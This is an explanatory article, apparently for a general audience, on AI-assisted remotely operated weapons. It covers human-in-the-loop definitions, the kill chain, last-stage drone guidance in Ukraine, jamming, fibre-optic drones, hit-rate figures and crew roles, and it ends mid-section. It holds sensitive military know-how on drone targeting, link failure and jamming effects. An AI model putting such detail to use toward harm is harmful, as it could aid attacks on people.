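# Remotely operated weapons with AI on board and the human in the loop

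## What is a remotely operated weapon with AI on board, and what does "human in the loop" mean?

A remotely operated weapon is one that a person controls or supervises from a distance over a data link. Armed drones are the best-known kind, but armies also use ground robots with machine guns and uncrewed boats full of explosives. Many of these weapons are now AI-assisted, meaning that onboard software does part of the navigating, detecting, tracking or striking while a person still authorises the attack. "Human in the loop" is the usual name for an arrangement in which the weapon attacks only after a person has authorised that attack.

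The weapon has three parts: a vehicle, a control station and a data link. The vehicle carries sensors, usually daylight and thermal cameras, and a gun, a missile or an explosive charge. The control station shows the operator what the sensors pick up and takes the operator's commands; it can be a cabin full of screens or a pair of goggles and a hand controller. The data link carries video to the operator and commands to the vehicle. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, then analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes the launching platform, the sensor, the targeting process and the communications links in the "weapon system", as well as the munition. The link is the fragile part, called the tether in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank. According to the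 paper, jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course.

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human approval once someone activates it. This is close to the wording of the US military's directive, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes. The difference is who approves the attack, which has little to do with how sophisticated the machine is. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a mine kills with no human involvement after activation, using a switch about as simple as a toaster's. A drone with excellent onboard image recognition can still require its operator's approval before it attacks.

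Headquarters also use AI software that sorts intelligence and recommends targets to staff officers. Examples include Ukraine's Delta, which gives units a shared picture of the battlefield, and the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting. Such software has no warhead, and people still have to turn its output into an order. CSIS would nevertheless widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select targets and direct weapons onto them without an operator, because it expects lethal decisions to be made increasingly in that software rather than in the drone. The wider definition seems right for software that sends the order itself, but it fits badly where an officer reads a recommendation and can ignore it.

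### From teletanks to first-person-view drones

Remotely controlled weapons predate the Second World War. In the 1930s the Soviet Union built radio-controlled tanks, known as teletanks, and the Red Army sent some against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. A crew in a second tank followed behind and drove the empty one by radio. Germany's Goliath, which entered service in 1942, was a knee-high tracked mine controlled through a cable. Its operator steered it towards a tank or a bunker and set it off. Neither machine sent back a picture, so the operator had to keep it in sight. Self-guided weapons came out of the same war but were developed separately. A submarine crew chose which ship to fire the German Wren torpedo at. As Scharre and Horowitz describe it, the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones, which corrected the crew's aim by steering the torpedo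 towards the noise of a ship's propeller.

With the American Predator drone, the operator no longer had to be nearby, because a camera and a satellite link let a pilot and a sensor operator fly it from another continent. The Predator first flew in 1994 as an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. In 2001 the United States fitted it with Hellfire missiles and used it over Afghanistan. It had little AI. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz still described drones as remotely piloted aircraft with little automation and a person in control of every use of a weapon.

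Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made armed drones cheap and common. A first-person-view drone is a small aircraft, typically a quadcopter, carrying an explosive charge that a pilot flies into the target while watching through the drone's camera. CSIS estimates that drones of all kinds now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. Both armies jam the links between pilots and drones. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that, because of this jamming, the war has shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary as well as useful. Some drones now combine remote control with self-guidance. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the targets on their screens, but according to Just Security each drone could also adjust its own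 flight path after losing the signal.

### The kill chain and the people in it

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. The American version, which appears in the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual on targeting, has six steps, and Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* explains them for lay readers. Imagine an armed drone circling over a road behind the front, on the watch for truck-mounted rocket launchers:

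1. Find: the drone's camera picks up a vehicle that could be a launcher.
2. Fix: the crew or the software works out exactly where the vehicle is.
3. Track: the camera follows the vehicle, so that its position stays current.
4. Target: the crew settles which weapon to use and how, checks the restrictions that apply, and gets permission.
5. Engage: the drone fires a missile or dives into the vehicle.
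6. Assess: someone looks at the result and decides whether a second attack is necessary.

A machine can take over one step without taking over the next, so Scharre and Horowitz think it is meaningless to call a weapon "autonomous" without naming the task. For example, a drone that finds and tracks targets by itself may still leave the fourth step entirely to people.

The operator is the person at the controls of one or more remotely operated weapons. The commander has legal authority over the operator and is responsible for the attack. Rules of engagement are orders on when, against whom and with whose permission soldiers may use force. Engagement authority is the power to permit an attack on a particular target. It belongs to a named post or rank, and the operator often lacks it. According to CSIS, three to six people work on one strike in a typical first-person-view drone mission in Ukraine: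 a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the charge, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that ends in an attack. The imaginary drone over the road can run this cycle in three settings, with the same airframe, camera and software.

When a human is in the loop, the software identifies a vehicle as a probable rocket launcher, draws a box round it on the operator's screen and waits. The operator looks at the picture, gets permission if the rules of engagement require it, and authorises the attack. The drone does not attack without her authorisation. If the link fails before she responds, the drone keeps circling or flies home.

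With the human on the loop, the software draws the same box and starts a countdown of, for example, ten seconds. The drone attacks when the countdown ends unless the operator presses a button to stop it. If a phone call, a second drone that needs attention or a moment's doubt keeps her from pressing it in time, the drone strikes. A broken link also matters more, because she can no longer stop the attack. Unless the designers have programmed the drone to break off when it loses contact, it continues without her supervision.

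With the human out of the loop, the crew gives the drone an area and a description of what to attack, then launches it. The drone finds a vehicle that fits the description and dives at it. Nobody sees the box on the screen, and the crew may not learn what the drone hit until later, if at all.

Definitions of the first setting differ on how much the person must decide. Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition, quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), covers robots that select targets and use force "only with a human command". Under this definition, the machine may propose the target and the person may simply agree. Scharre and Horowitz require a human to have decided to attack the particular target or group of targets. An operator who accepts each proposed target within a second easily meets the Human Rights Watch definition, but it is debatable whether she has decided anything in Scharre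 and Horowitz's sense.

Weapons with the human on the loop are old and fairly common. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun, has protected American warships since 1980. Horowitz explains that a person normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch it to automatic mode when too many missiles or aircraft are coming in for a person to handle. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can work this way.

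Clear cases with the human out of the loop are much rarer. Scharre and Horowitz found one such loitering munition in service in 2015, the Israeli Harpy, which searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one without its crew knowing which. More recent claims come from the war in Ukraine and are hard to check. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that it carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. If it had no antenna, nobody could have called it off by radio, but a crew could still have chosen the target by loading coordinates or an image before launch. CSIS calls Russia's V2U, a drone that reportedly finds and attacks targets alone, fully autonomous, but also holds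 that no one has fielded a drone that truly does the whole job by itself.

Whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop is often a matter of choice. Just Security notes that the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still make the final decision on each target, so in practice the human was in the loop. A buyer with different rules could presumably run the same aircraft with the operator on the loop.

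Outsiders can find it hard to establish the setting at all, as with South Korea's SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes cameras, heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software that can spot a person two miles away by day and one mile away at night. The gun can issue a spoken warning and recognise a surrender, such as when someone drops a weapon and raises both hands. Its light machine gun can fire at targets up to 800 metres away, but whether it can do so without a soldier's command is disputed.

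Velez-Green sets out evidence that the Samsung gun can fire by itself. In 2007 the head of the Samsung team said that the ultimate decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot", which Velez-Green takes to imply that the robot is able to make it. This inference is weak, because an engineer could say the same about a gun that cannot fire by itself. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research is stronger evidence, because it states outright that the gun has an autonomous mode. Samsung Techwin denied this. The company said in 2007 that a person must use a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Velez-Green concludes that outsiders cannot be sure, and adds that neither the company nor the government could risk admitting to an autonomous mode after the bad press about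 killer robots on the border.

The setting would make a large practical difference. Velez-Green writes that Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat any human in the zone as an enemy. A soldier who must authorise each burst can notice that the figure on the screen is a lost farmer or a defector, but one who only supervises has to notice it before the gun fires on its own. Velez-Green favours such guns on this border, but accepts that a supervising operator would probably be too late to save the first people the gun wrongly targeted, and could only switch it off to prevent further deaths.

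### Which loop?

So far, "the loop" has meant the decision to attack a particular target. People often talk about a "human in the loop" without saying which loop they mean, so the same weapon can be described as having a human in the loop or out of it. A writer in Providence, an American magazine on religion and foreign policy, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot detects an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates the best course to hit it. The human is in the loop if it includes the pilot's decision to fire, but not if it covers only the missile's flight.

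Scharre and Horowitz take the second view of such missiles because the pilot chooses the particular aircraft to attack, rather than merely pressing a button. At long range the pilot never sees the target, even in a picture, and relies on what a computer reports. Some missiles are launched with no data on the particular target and look for one only when their seeker switches on. But the pilot fires so that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's view at that point. The crew of a Harpy also cannot choose again after launch, but their weapon searches a wide area for any radar of the right type. An AI-assisted drone whose software steers the last seconds of the dive, after the operator has marked a vehicle, is more like the missile because it has little freedom to find another target.

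Horowitz distinguishes a tactical loop, which covers the individual engagement, from an operational loop, which covers the commander's decision to approve a mission and send forces out. He writes that there is always a human responsible in the operational sense. This is true, but it means that almost every weapon has a human in the operational loop, including the Harpy, because someone ordered its launch. Horowitz helped to write the three definitions in 2015 and later worked in the Pentagon office that revised American policy on these weapons. He now suggests replacing "in", "on" and "out of the loop" with talk of human judgment and responsibility, because the older phrases imply continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided missiles lack. DiNapoli also thinks the concept is no longer useful now that systems have grown more complex. But "responsibility" is a looser word than "loop", since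 a commander can be responsible for a strike on a vehicle that no person ever looked at. The older terms at least let people ask whether anyone approved a particular attack on a particular target, provided the speaker says which loop is meant.

Even that question has no clear answer when the target is a group. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the software has to search for them one by one. A commander chose the formation, but nobody chose the individual tank that a drone finds, and that tank may not have belonged to the formation at all.

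## Which parts of an attack does the machine do, and which does the operator do?

The division of work between machine and operator varies with the step of the attack and how much AI the weapon carries. Suppose a Ukrainian drone crew has permission to destroy a Russian supply truck on a road behind the front. If the drone has little onboard AI, the pilot does nearly everything by hand. If it has some, the pilot marks the truck and last-stage guidance software steers the drone into it during the final seconds, even if the link fails. If it has a lot, the drone can fly to the road, find a truck and dive into it without a link.

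All three kinds are in use in Ukraine. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), AI guidance spread widely in 2025 among short-range drones and in 2026 among the fixed-wing drones that attack supply roads further behind the front line.

| Step | Little onboard AI | Some onboard AI | Much onboard AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Pilot steers by video | Pilot steers; software may hold the course if the signal drops | Software follows a planned route |
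| Detection | Pilot or a reconnaissance crew spots the truck | Pilot spots it, sometimes with software highlighting objects | Software scans the area |
| Classification | Pilot judges what it is | Pilot judges, sometimes with a suggested label | Software assigns a label; operator checks it if the link works |
| Marking the target | No separate step | Pilot marks the truck on the screen | Software locks on, with or without the operator's confirmation |
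| Tracking | Pilot, by eye | Software | Software |
| Final approach | Pilot steers | Software steers; pilot can correct it while the link lasts | Software steers |
| Detonation | Charge explodes on impact | Same | Same |
| Damage assessment | People study video, usually from another drone | Same | Same, if anyone has a picture |

### From launch to damage assessment

On a basic drone, navigation takes two people. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian drone team. The drones had no compass or satellite receiver, so the pilot relied on knowledge of the terrain and on a navigator, who watched video from other drones and told the pilot where to fly. Software can take over navigation without making any decision about the target. According to an official account in Euromaidan Press, the drone's computer works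 out its position without GPS by comparing the roads, rivers and landscape below with stored satellite images.

The main source for the next steps is CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. The software first picks out anything in the camera picture that could be a target. It then classifies the object, for example as a vehicle, person or building, and follows it from frame to frame. CSIS puts the average range of this recognition in combat at 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres in earlier versions.

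Classification is probably the hardest step to hand over to the machine. ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition module that CSIS describes, can label infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. But the label "truck" only describes a shape, and whether the crew may attack a truck depends on who is using it and for what. An operator can use context to judge this, such as the depot the truck came from or the market it is heading for. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares the camera picture with stored examples and does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. When a drone classifies targets alone, people have to supply the context in advance, for example by establishing before launch that only military traffic uses the road.

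The pilot of a basic drone authorises an attack by continuing to fly at the target, and can call it off by turning away. There is no separate step for marking the target. With last-stage guidance, the pilot authorises the attack in a single act at a definite moment. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS how its module works. The pilot finds a moving truck in a zoomed part of the picture and flips one switch, which puts a red square round the truck and lets the software take over the flying.

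Detonation is much the same at every level. In Jajcay's team, the charge failed to explode after the drone had hit its target in about 10 per cent of sorties, which better guidance would not have prevented. An exploding drone destroys its own camera, so someone else has to check the result. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, describes how Russian crews keep the reconnaissance drone that found the target overhead to confirm the damage. Far behind the front there may be no second drone, and the crew then has only the last frames of video, which show where the attacking drone was heading but not the damage it did.

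### Delay, bandwidth, terrain and jamming

Suppose the video reaches the operator 1.5 seconds late and the truck is moving at 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour. The truck is then 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 metres from where she sees it, roughly three truck lengths. If her command takes another half-second to reach the drone, the truck has moved 30 metres since the frame she was looking at was filmed. She can aim ahead of the truck, but only while the driver keeps the same speed and direction. The drone is moving too. At 25 metres a second it covers 37.5 metres in 1.5 seconds, so at the moment of impact the operator's video still shows the truck well ahead of the drone.

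CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds. That seems high for a short radio link, since hobbyists race similar drones around obstacle courses, but relays and digital video both add time.

Bandwidth limits the quality of the operator's video. Video sharp enough to tell a military truck from a civilian one takes up far more bandwidth than a command to turn or stop. CSIS found analogue video still in wide use despite its poor resolution, because it is cheap and reliable. Jajcay recalls as many as a dozen teams competing for a handful of frequencies and waiting up to half an hour to take off. Onboard recognition eases the shortage because the drone no longer has to send its video to a computer on the ground, though an operator who has to approve the target still needs to see it.

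Tall buildings block radio signals just as hills do, and the signal tends to weaken as the drone descends, which is when the pilot needs it most. Jajcay's colleagues sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there. Small targets such as a doorway or basement entrance were much harder to hit this way.

Jamming was his team's biggest cause of failure. A jammer transmits noise on the drone's frequencies, which drowns out the video, the commands or both. Enemy jamming caused 31 per cent of the team's sorties to fail. Unannounced jamming by their own side accounted for about another 3 per cent, and interference from other drones for at least 3 per cent more. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, so a pilot may have a good signal until the final approach.

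### How last-stage guidance works

With last-stage guidance, the final dive doesn't depend on the link to the operator. After the operator marks a target such as a truck, the software searches each new video frame for the patch that best matches the marked area and steers the drone towards it. Because the camera and the computer are both on the drone, the delay in the operator's video no longer affects the aim. In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm tracks the target and another controls the flight, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

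The software follows a pattern in a picture, so the box can slip onto the wrong object if smoke hides the truck or a similar truck overtakes it. Precision is also modest. Ukrainian soldiers told CSIS they expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", meaning the drone will probably strike a tank but not necessarily its weakest point. VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems, lets the pilot nudge the drone towards a better spot while the link still works.

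### The last moment at which a person can stop the attack

The pilot of a basic drone can turn it away from the target until a moment before impact. That moment is as long as the link delay plus the pilot's reaction time. If the link fails, the drone usually crashes or misses.

With last-stage guidance, a drone can complete an attack after the operator has lost the power to stop it. Suppose the operator marks a truck when the drone is 500 metres away from it, the drone flies at 25 metres a second, and a jammer cuts the link 250 metres from the truck. If the truck stays still, the dive takes 20 seconds. The operator can call off the attack during the first ten seconds, minus the time lost to signal delay and reaction, if the system accepts an abort command after lock-on. If a bus pulls up beside the truck during the last ten seconds, nobody can call off the attack, and the drone will still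 hit the truck.

If a drone flies its whole mission without a link, the operator's last chance to stop it is at launch. ARI, an American advocacy group that works on AI policy, considers lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. It also points out that the risk of an unintended attack is highest then, because people cannot recall the weapon.

A weapon that loses its link is autonomous only if nobody had approved the target by then. If the operator marked a truck before the jamming began, the drone is finishing an attack that she authorised. She can no longer call it off, just as a gunner cannot recall a shell, but she chose the target. If the link fails before she has marked anything, and the software then finds a truck and attacks it, nobody approved that target. The two strikes may look identical on video, even though a human was in the loop only for the first.

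Published accounts often don't distinguish clearly between steering the weapon and choosing its target. CSIS writes that a drone with last-stage guidance proceeds "without a human in the loop" after locking on, which is true of the steering but not of the choice of target. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports that Ukrainian loitering munitions release force without human approval in the terminal stage. This could mean either that the munition completes an approved attack or that it chooses what to attack.

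Reacquisition, in which the software loses a target and searches for it again, is a borderline case. If the truck drives behind some trees and the software finds the same truck on the other side, the operator's approval still covers it. In a convoy of identical trucks, however, the software may well lock onto a different one. What the approval covers then depends on how long and over how wide an area the software may search, and on whether the operator approved one truck or the whole convoy.

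### What the drone does when the link fails

Someone has to decide before launch what the drone will do if it loses contact. There are four basic options:

- **Return.** The drone flies home or back to where it last had a signal. This is common on consumer drones, but it requires a way to navigate without the operator and enough battery for the trip.
- **Abort.** The drone breaks off and lands or crashes. The army loses the drone and may leave an unexploded charge on the ground.
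- **Continue.** The drone carries on with what it was doing. If the operator has marked a target, it completes the attack. If she has not, it may simply hold its course until the signal comes back. VGI-9 has a mode that keeps height, speed and direction constant through a jammed area, after which the pilot takes over again.
- **Search.** The drone looks for a target in the area and attacks what it finds.

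The first two keep a human in the loop, and so does continuing, as long as the drone attacks only a target the operator has already marked. Searching does not, unless the drone regains contact and waits for approval. The crew still chooses the area and the kind of target, and much depends on how well they choose. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target but relied on a map that people had drawn. One expert UNN interviewed worries that a navigation error on a long flight, such as 200 kilometres, could lead a drone to endanger friendly troops or civilians.

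In the first half of 2025, drones that could search for their own targets were still largely an ambition. CSIS held that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, and in June the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. By 2026, the same institute's George Barros was saying that the Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, had guidance that let it select its target independently, even without a connection (Modern Ghana, *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*). In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, similarly says that Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornets to a loosely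 defined area more than 160 kilometres away, where AI steers them onto any Russian military targets they come across.

A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, 2026). Ukraine's defence ministry maintains that a human still makes the decision to strike. Both accounts could be true if an operator confirms the target whenever the link allows it, or if the ministry counts the decision to launch as the decision to strike. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. If so, whether a Hornet has a human in the loop could depend on the signal during that flight. How often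 an operator is in the loop is not public.

### Keeping control through a cable

A fibre-optic cable solves the jamming problem without making the drone more autonomous. The drone unwinds a thin glass thread as it flies. According to Forces News (2026), the thread carries the operator's commands one way and high-resolution video and flight data the other. Jammers cannot affect it, so the pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. Molloy adds that such drones can fly down stairwells and into basements, where a radio signal would fail.

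She puts the typical range in January 2026 at 15 to 25 kilometres, with later reports of 40 to 50. The spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive. The thread catches on trees, so pilots have to fly slowly through woodland, where soldiers have shot the drones down with shotguns. Jajcay notes that the drones cannot easily circle a target or double back without tangling the thread. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350.

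Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's fibre-optic drones were far more effective than AI-based targeting. That comparison is hard to check, but the cable weakens Horowitz's argument that jamming has made AI-enabled weapons necessary. Within a few tens of kilometres of the front, an army can keep the pilot in control if it accepts the cost and clumsiness of the cable. The argument is much stronger for strikes at 100 or 200 kilometres, beyond the reach of any cable now in use.

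### How often do guided drones hit?

In the best-known comparison, CSIS reports that drones without autonomous navigation succeed in around 10 to 20 per cent of attacks, and drones with it in around 70 to 80 per cent, so one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. The figures come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the guidance, rather than from a trial by CSIS. Nobody independent seems to have checked them since. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeated them in April 2026, with CSIS as its only source.

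The gain also depends on the pilot. In the same study, CSIS puts the success rate of highly skilled operators without guidance at 30 to 50 per cent. If guided drones reach 70 to 80 per cent whoever flies them, guidance roughly doubles a very good pilot's success rate and multiplies a poor pilot's by four or more.

Jajcay's figures are the most detailed for unguided drones, although they come from one team's own records. In 43 per cent of sorties, the drone hit the intended target and exploded. If he includes missions the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming, the rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent, which is close to CSIS's figure. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of sorties. If guidance had turned all of those into hits, the team's rate would have been 74 per cent. By this rough estimate, the 70 to 80 per cent claimed for guided drones is possible, but only if guidance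 turns almost every jammed sortie into a hit or also prevents many ordinary misses.

*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports the newest published result, from a test in September 2026. Brave1 is the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster. The drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Seven manufacturers had up to three attempts each, and six of them made the two hits needed to pass.

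This is encouraging evidence that the technology works on moving vehicles. A Ukrainian soldier whose unit had tried AI targeting had earlier complained to Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. But three attempts are too few to establish a hit rate. A module that hits half the time has a 50 per cent chance of hitting at least twice in three attempts, and one that hits 70 per cent of the time has a 78 per cent chance. The ministry also ran the test itself, and its description mentions no jamming or decoys.

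Other figures cover successful strikes but not the number of attempts. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but this could be just because the army is launching more guided drones. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 by drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres. Outside analysts assessed these strikes, so the count is more independent than the ministry's, but it also leaves out the drones that missed.

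Last-stage guidance very likely improves the odds of a hit, particularly under jamming. A pilot quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* was certain that he could not have hit a target some 20 kilometres away without it. The size of the improvement is uncertain. A hit rate measures only whether the drone reached the target, so a drone that hits a civilian van the operator mistook for a military one can count as a success.

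### Large drones, ground robots and uncrewed wingmen

On a large remotely piloted aircraft such as the American Reaper, the crew keeps a camera and a laser on the target, and a laser-guided missile flies to the laser spot. The crew usually controls the aircraft through a satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the Earth. A signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to travel up and back down, so the video and the crew's response together take almost half a second, not counting processing time. The delay matters less than it would on a small attack drone, because the crew does not have to steer the aircraft into the target. If a civilian appears after launch, the crew can often move the laser spot to open ground, and the missile will follow it. An expensive aircraft with little AI can therefore give its crew more time to reconsider than a cheap drone with last-stage guidance, as long as the satellite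 link holds.

Ground robots have a worse radio link than flying drones because hills, trees and buildings block signals close to the ground. But a ground robot can stop when it loses contact, which a drone in flight cannot. In April 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had taken a Russian position with ground robots and drones alone, and that such robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. The Decoder cautions against taking the word "unmanned" literally, since soldiers were still driving the robots by remote control in a comparable attack near Kharkiv in December 2024. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to develop autonomous navigation for ground vehicles, although recognition software can already help aim a turret mounted on one.

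Uncrewed wingmen are jet aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters and carry sensors or missiles. The US Air Force first flew prototypes of its version, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, in 2025. That December, an Australian Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with an AMRAAM missile while an operator aboard a surveillance aircraft oversaw the engagement. Fighter pilots cannot steer a second jet while flying their own, so they use supervisory control, which means they set a task, such as searching an area or holding a position, and the software does the flying. The wingman's software therefore does far more of the navigating than a first-person-view drone's, even when a person decides on every shot. The wingman also needs a plan for losing its link. Returning makes much more sense for it than for a drone built to explode, because it costs millions of dollars and can land again.

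## How does the soldier's job change?

A machine gunner in a trench loads, aims, fires and clears stoppages, and chooses targets from what he sees and hears around him. If the gun sits on a ground robot several kilometres away, the operator still aims and fires, but has to work out from video whether a shape in the treeline is an enemy soldier, a comrade or a civilian. Onboard AI reduces the manual work further. A pilot whose drone has last-stage guidance marks a truck, and the software flies the last few hundred metres. The soldier's job is then mostly to watch and interpret video, and to decide whether to attack.

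*An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), a survey of American Predator and Reaper crews, estimates that a full-time operator spends 30 to 50 hours a week watching live battlefield video. Ukrainian operators have a more varied job. *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (2026), a study by the Ukrainian veterans' support organisation Veteran Hub, reports that the same person may fly the drone, repair it, handle explosives, drive, report on the fighting and accompany assault groups from the air.

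### The crews of large and small drones

An American Predator or Reaper has a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator. The pilot is an officer and the other two are enlisted. Crews work in shifts, and one crew can hand over an aircraft to the next in flight. A separate team near the runway usually handles take-off and landing.

The make-up of a small Ukrainian team depends on the drone and the mission. The full report of the Veteran Hub study (Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia, 2026) lists operators, engineers, mechanics, explosives specialists and drivers as possible members. One person often does more than one of these jobs.

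| Post | Main work | Skills it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Large American drone** | | |
| Pilot | Flies the aircraft, talks to ground forces, fires the missile | Flying, radio procedure, rules of engagement |
| Sensor operator | Points the cameras, keeps the laser on the target | Reading video, steady tracking |
| Mission intelligence coordinator | Supplies the crew with intelligence and passes on what they see | Analysis, knowledge of the area |
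| **Small Ukrainian drone** | | |
| Pilot | Flies the drone into the target | Manual flying, memory for terrain, a sense of where the jamming is |
| Navigator | Watches video from other drones and directs the pilot | Map reading, recognising vehicles |
| Engineer or explosives specialist | Repairs the drone, sets its frequencies, attaches the charge | Electronics, safe handling of explosives |
| Driver | Takes the team and its equipment to the launch site and back | Driving in the dark, concealment |
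| Commander | Decides whether to attack | Knowledge of the units nearby, rules of engagement |

Russian teams are about the same size. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) describes Rubicon, an elite Russian drone organisation whose quadcopter teams mostly have three members under a sergeant. An officer leads each reconnaissance-strike team, which has seven members, including pilots for the search drone and the attack drone.

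Training times differ much more than crew sizes. The US Air Force takes roughly a year to train a new officer as a Reaper pilot and about half as long to train a sensor operator. A basic Ukrainian course for first-person-view pilots typically lasts a few weeks, and new pilots learn much of the rest in their units. Militarnyi's *More than 5,000 UAV Operators Trained for Ukrainian Defense Forces* gives the Ukrainian defence ministry's count for 2025, which covers public and private schools.

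A person can learn to fly a drone in a few weeks, but learning to fly it well under fire takes longer. At a competition in May 2026, the Kyiv Post interviewed nine leading Ukrainian pilots for *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026). The pilots, who were between 20 and 53 years old, said that practice, tactics, teamwork and technical knowledge mattered far more than reflexes. They also saw little value in a background in video games. Because all of them succeeded, they may underrate any talent they all share.

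Operating a ground robot takes different skills from flying a drone. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a Ukrainian official calls it a misconception that any drone pilot can sit down and run a ground robot mission. A drone flies over ditches, rubble and fallen trees, but a ground robot's operator has to find a way round them using a camera close to the ground.

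### Which skills lose value when software does the flying?

Manual flying skill loses the most value. If CSIS's figures are right, an average pilot with a guidance module hits more often than a highly skilled one without it, so months of practice at hitting a moving truck through a delayed video feed matter much less. Remembering the terrain also matters less when the drone can find its own position.

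Recognising the target becomes more important. A pilot who flies by hand sees a truck more clearly as the weapon gets closer, but with last-stage guidance she may have to mark it from 500 metres, when it is still a small shape on a noisy screen. Software does little to help the engineer who fits the charge or the driver who hides the crew's car.

Pilots will still need to fly by hand when the software fails. If the tracking box slips from a truck to a bus, the pilot may have only a few seconds to take over, and she will do it badly if she has let the software fly every approach for months. An army can prevent this by making pilots train with the guidance switched off, but that uses up some of the training time the guidance was supposed to save. Pilots of fibre-optic drones without guidance still have to fly by hand all the way to the target.

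When a drone searches for targets by itself, the soldier does most of the skilled work before launch, and that work is more like an intelligence officer's than a pilot's.

### Does remote operation take soldiers out of danger?

Supporters of armed robots often cite a Ukrainian machine that held a front-line position for 45 days in place of infantry. The accounts closest to the event describe a single robot, a tracked Droid TW 12.7 with a heavy machine gun, which covered one crossroads. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief instead attributes the feat to Ukraine's "robot army" and dates it to late 2025.

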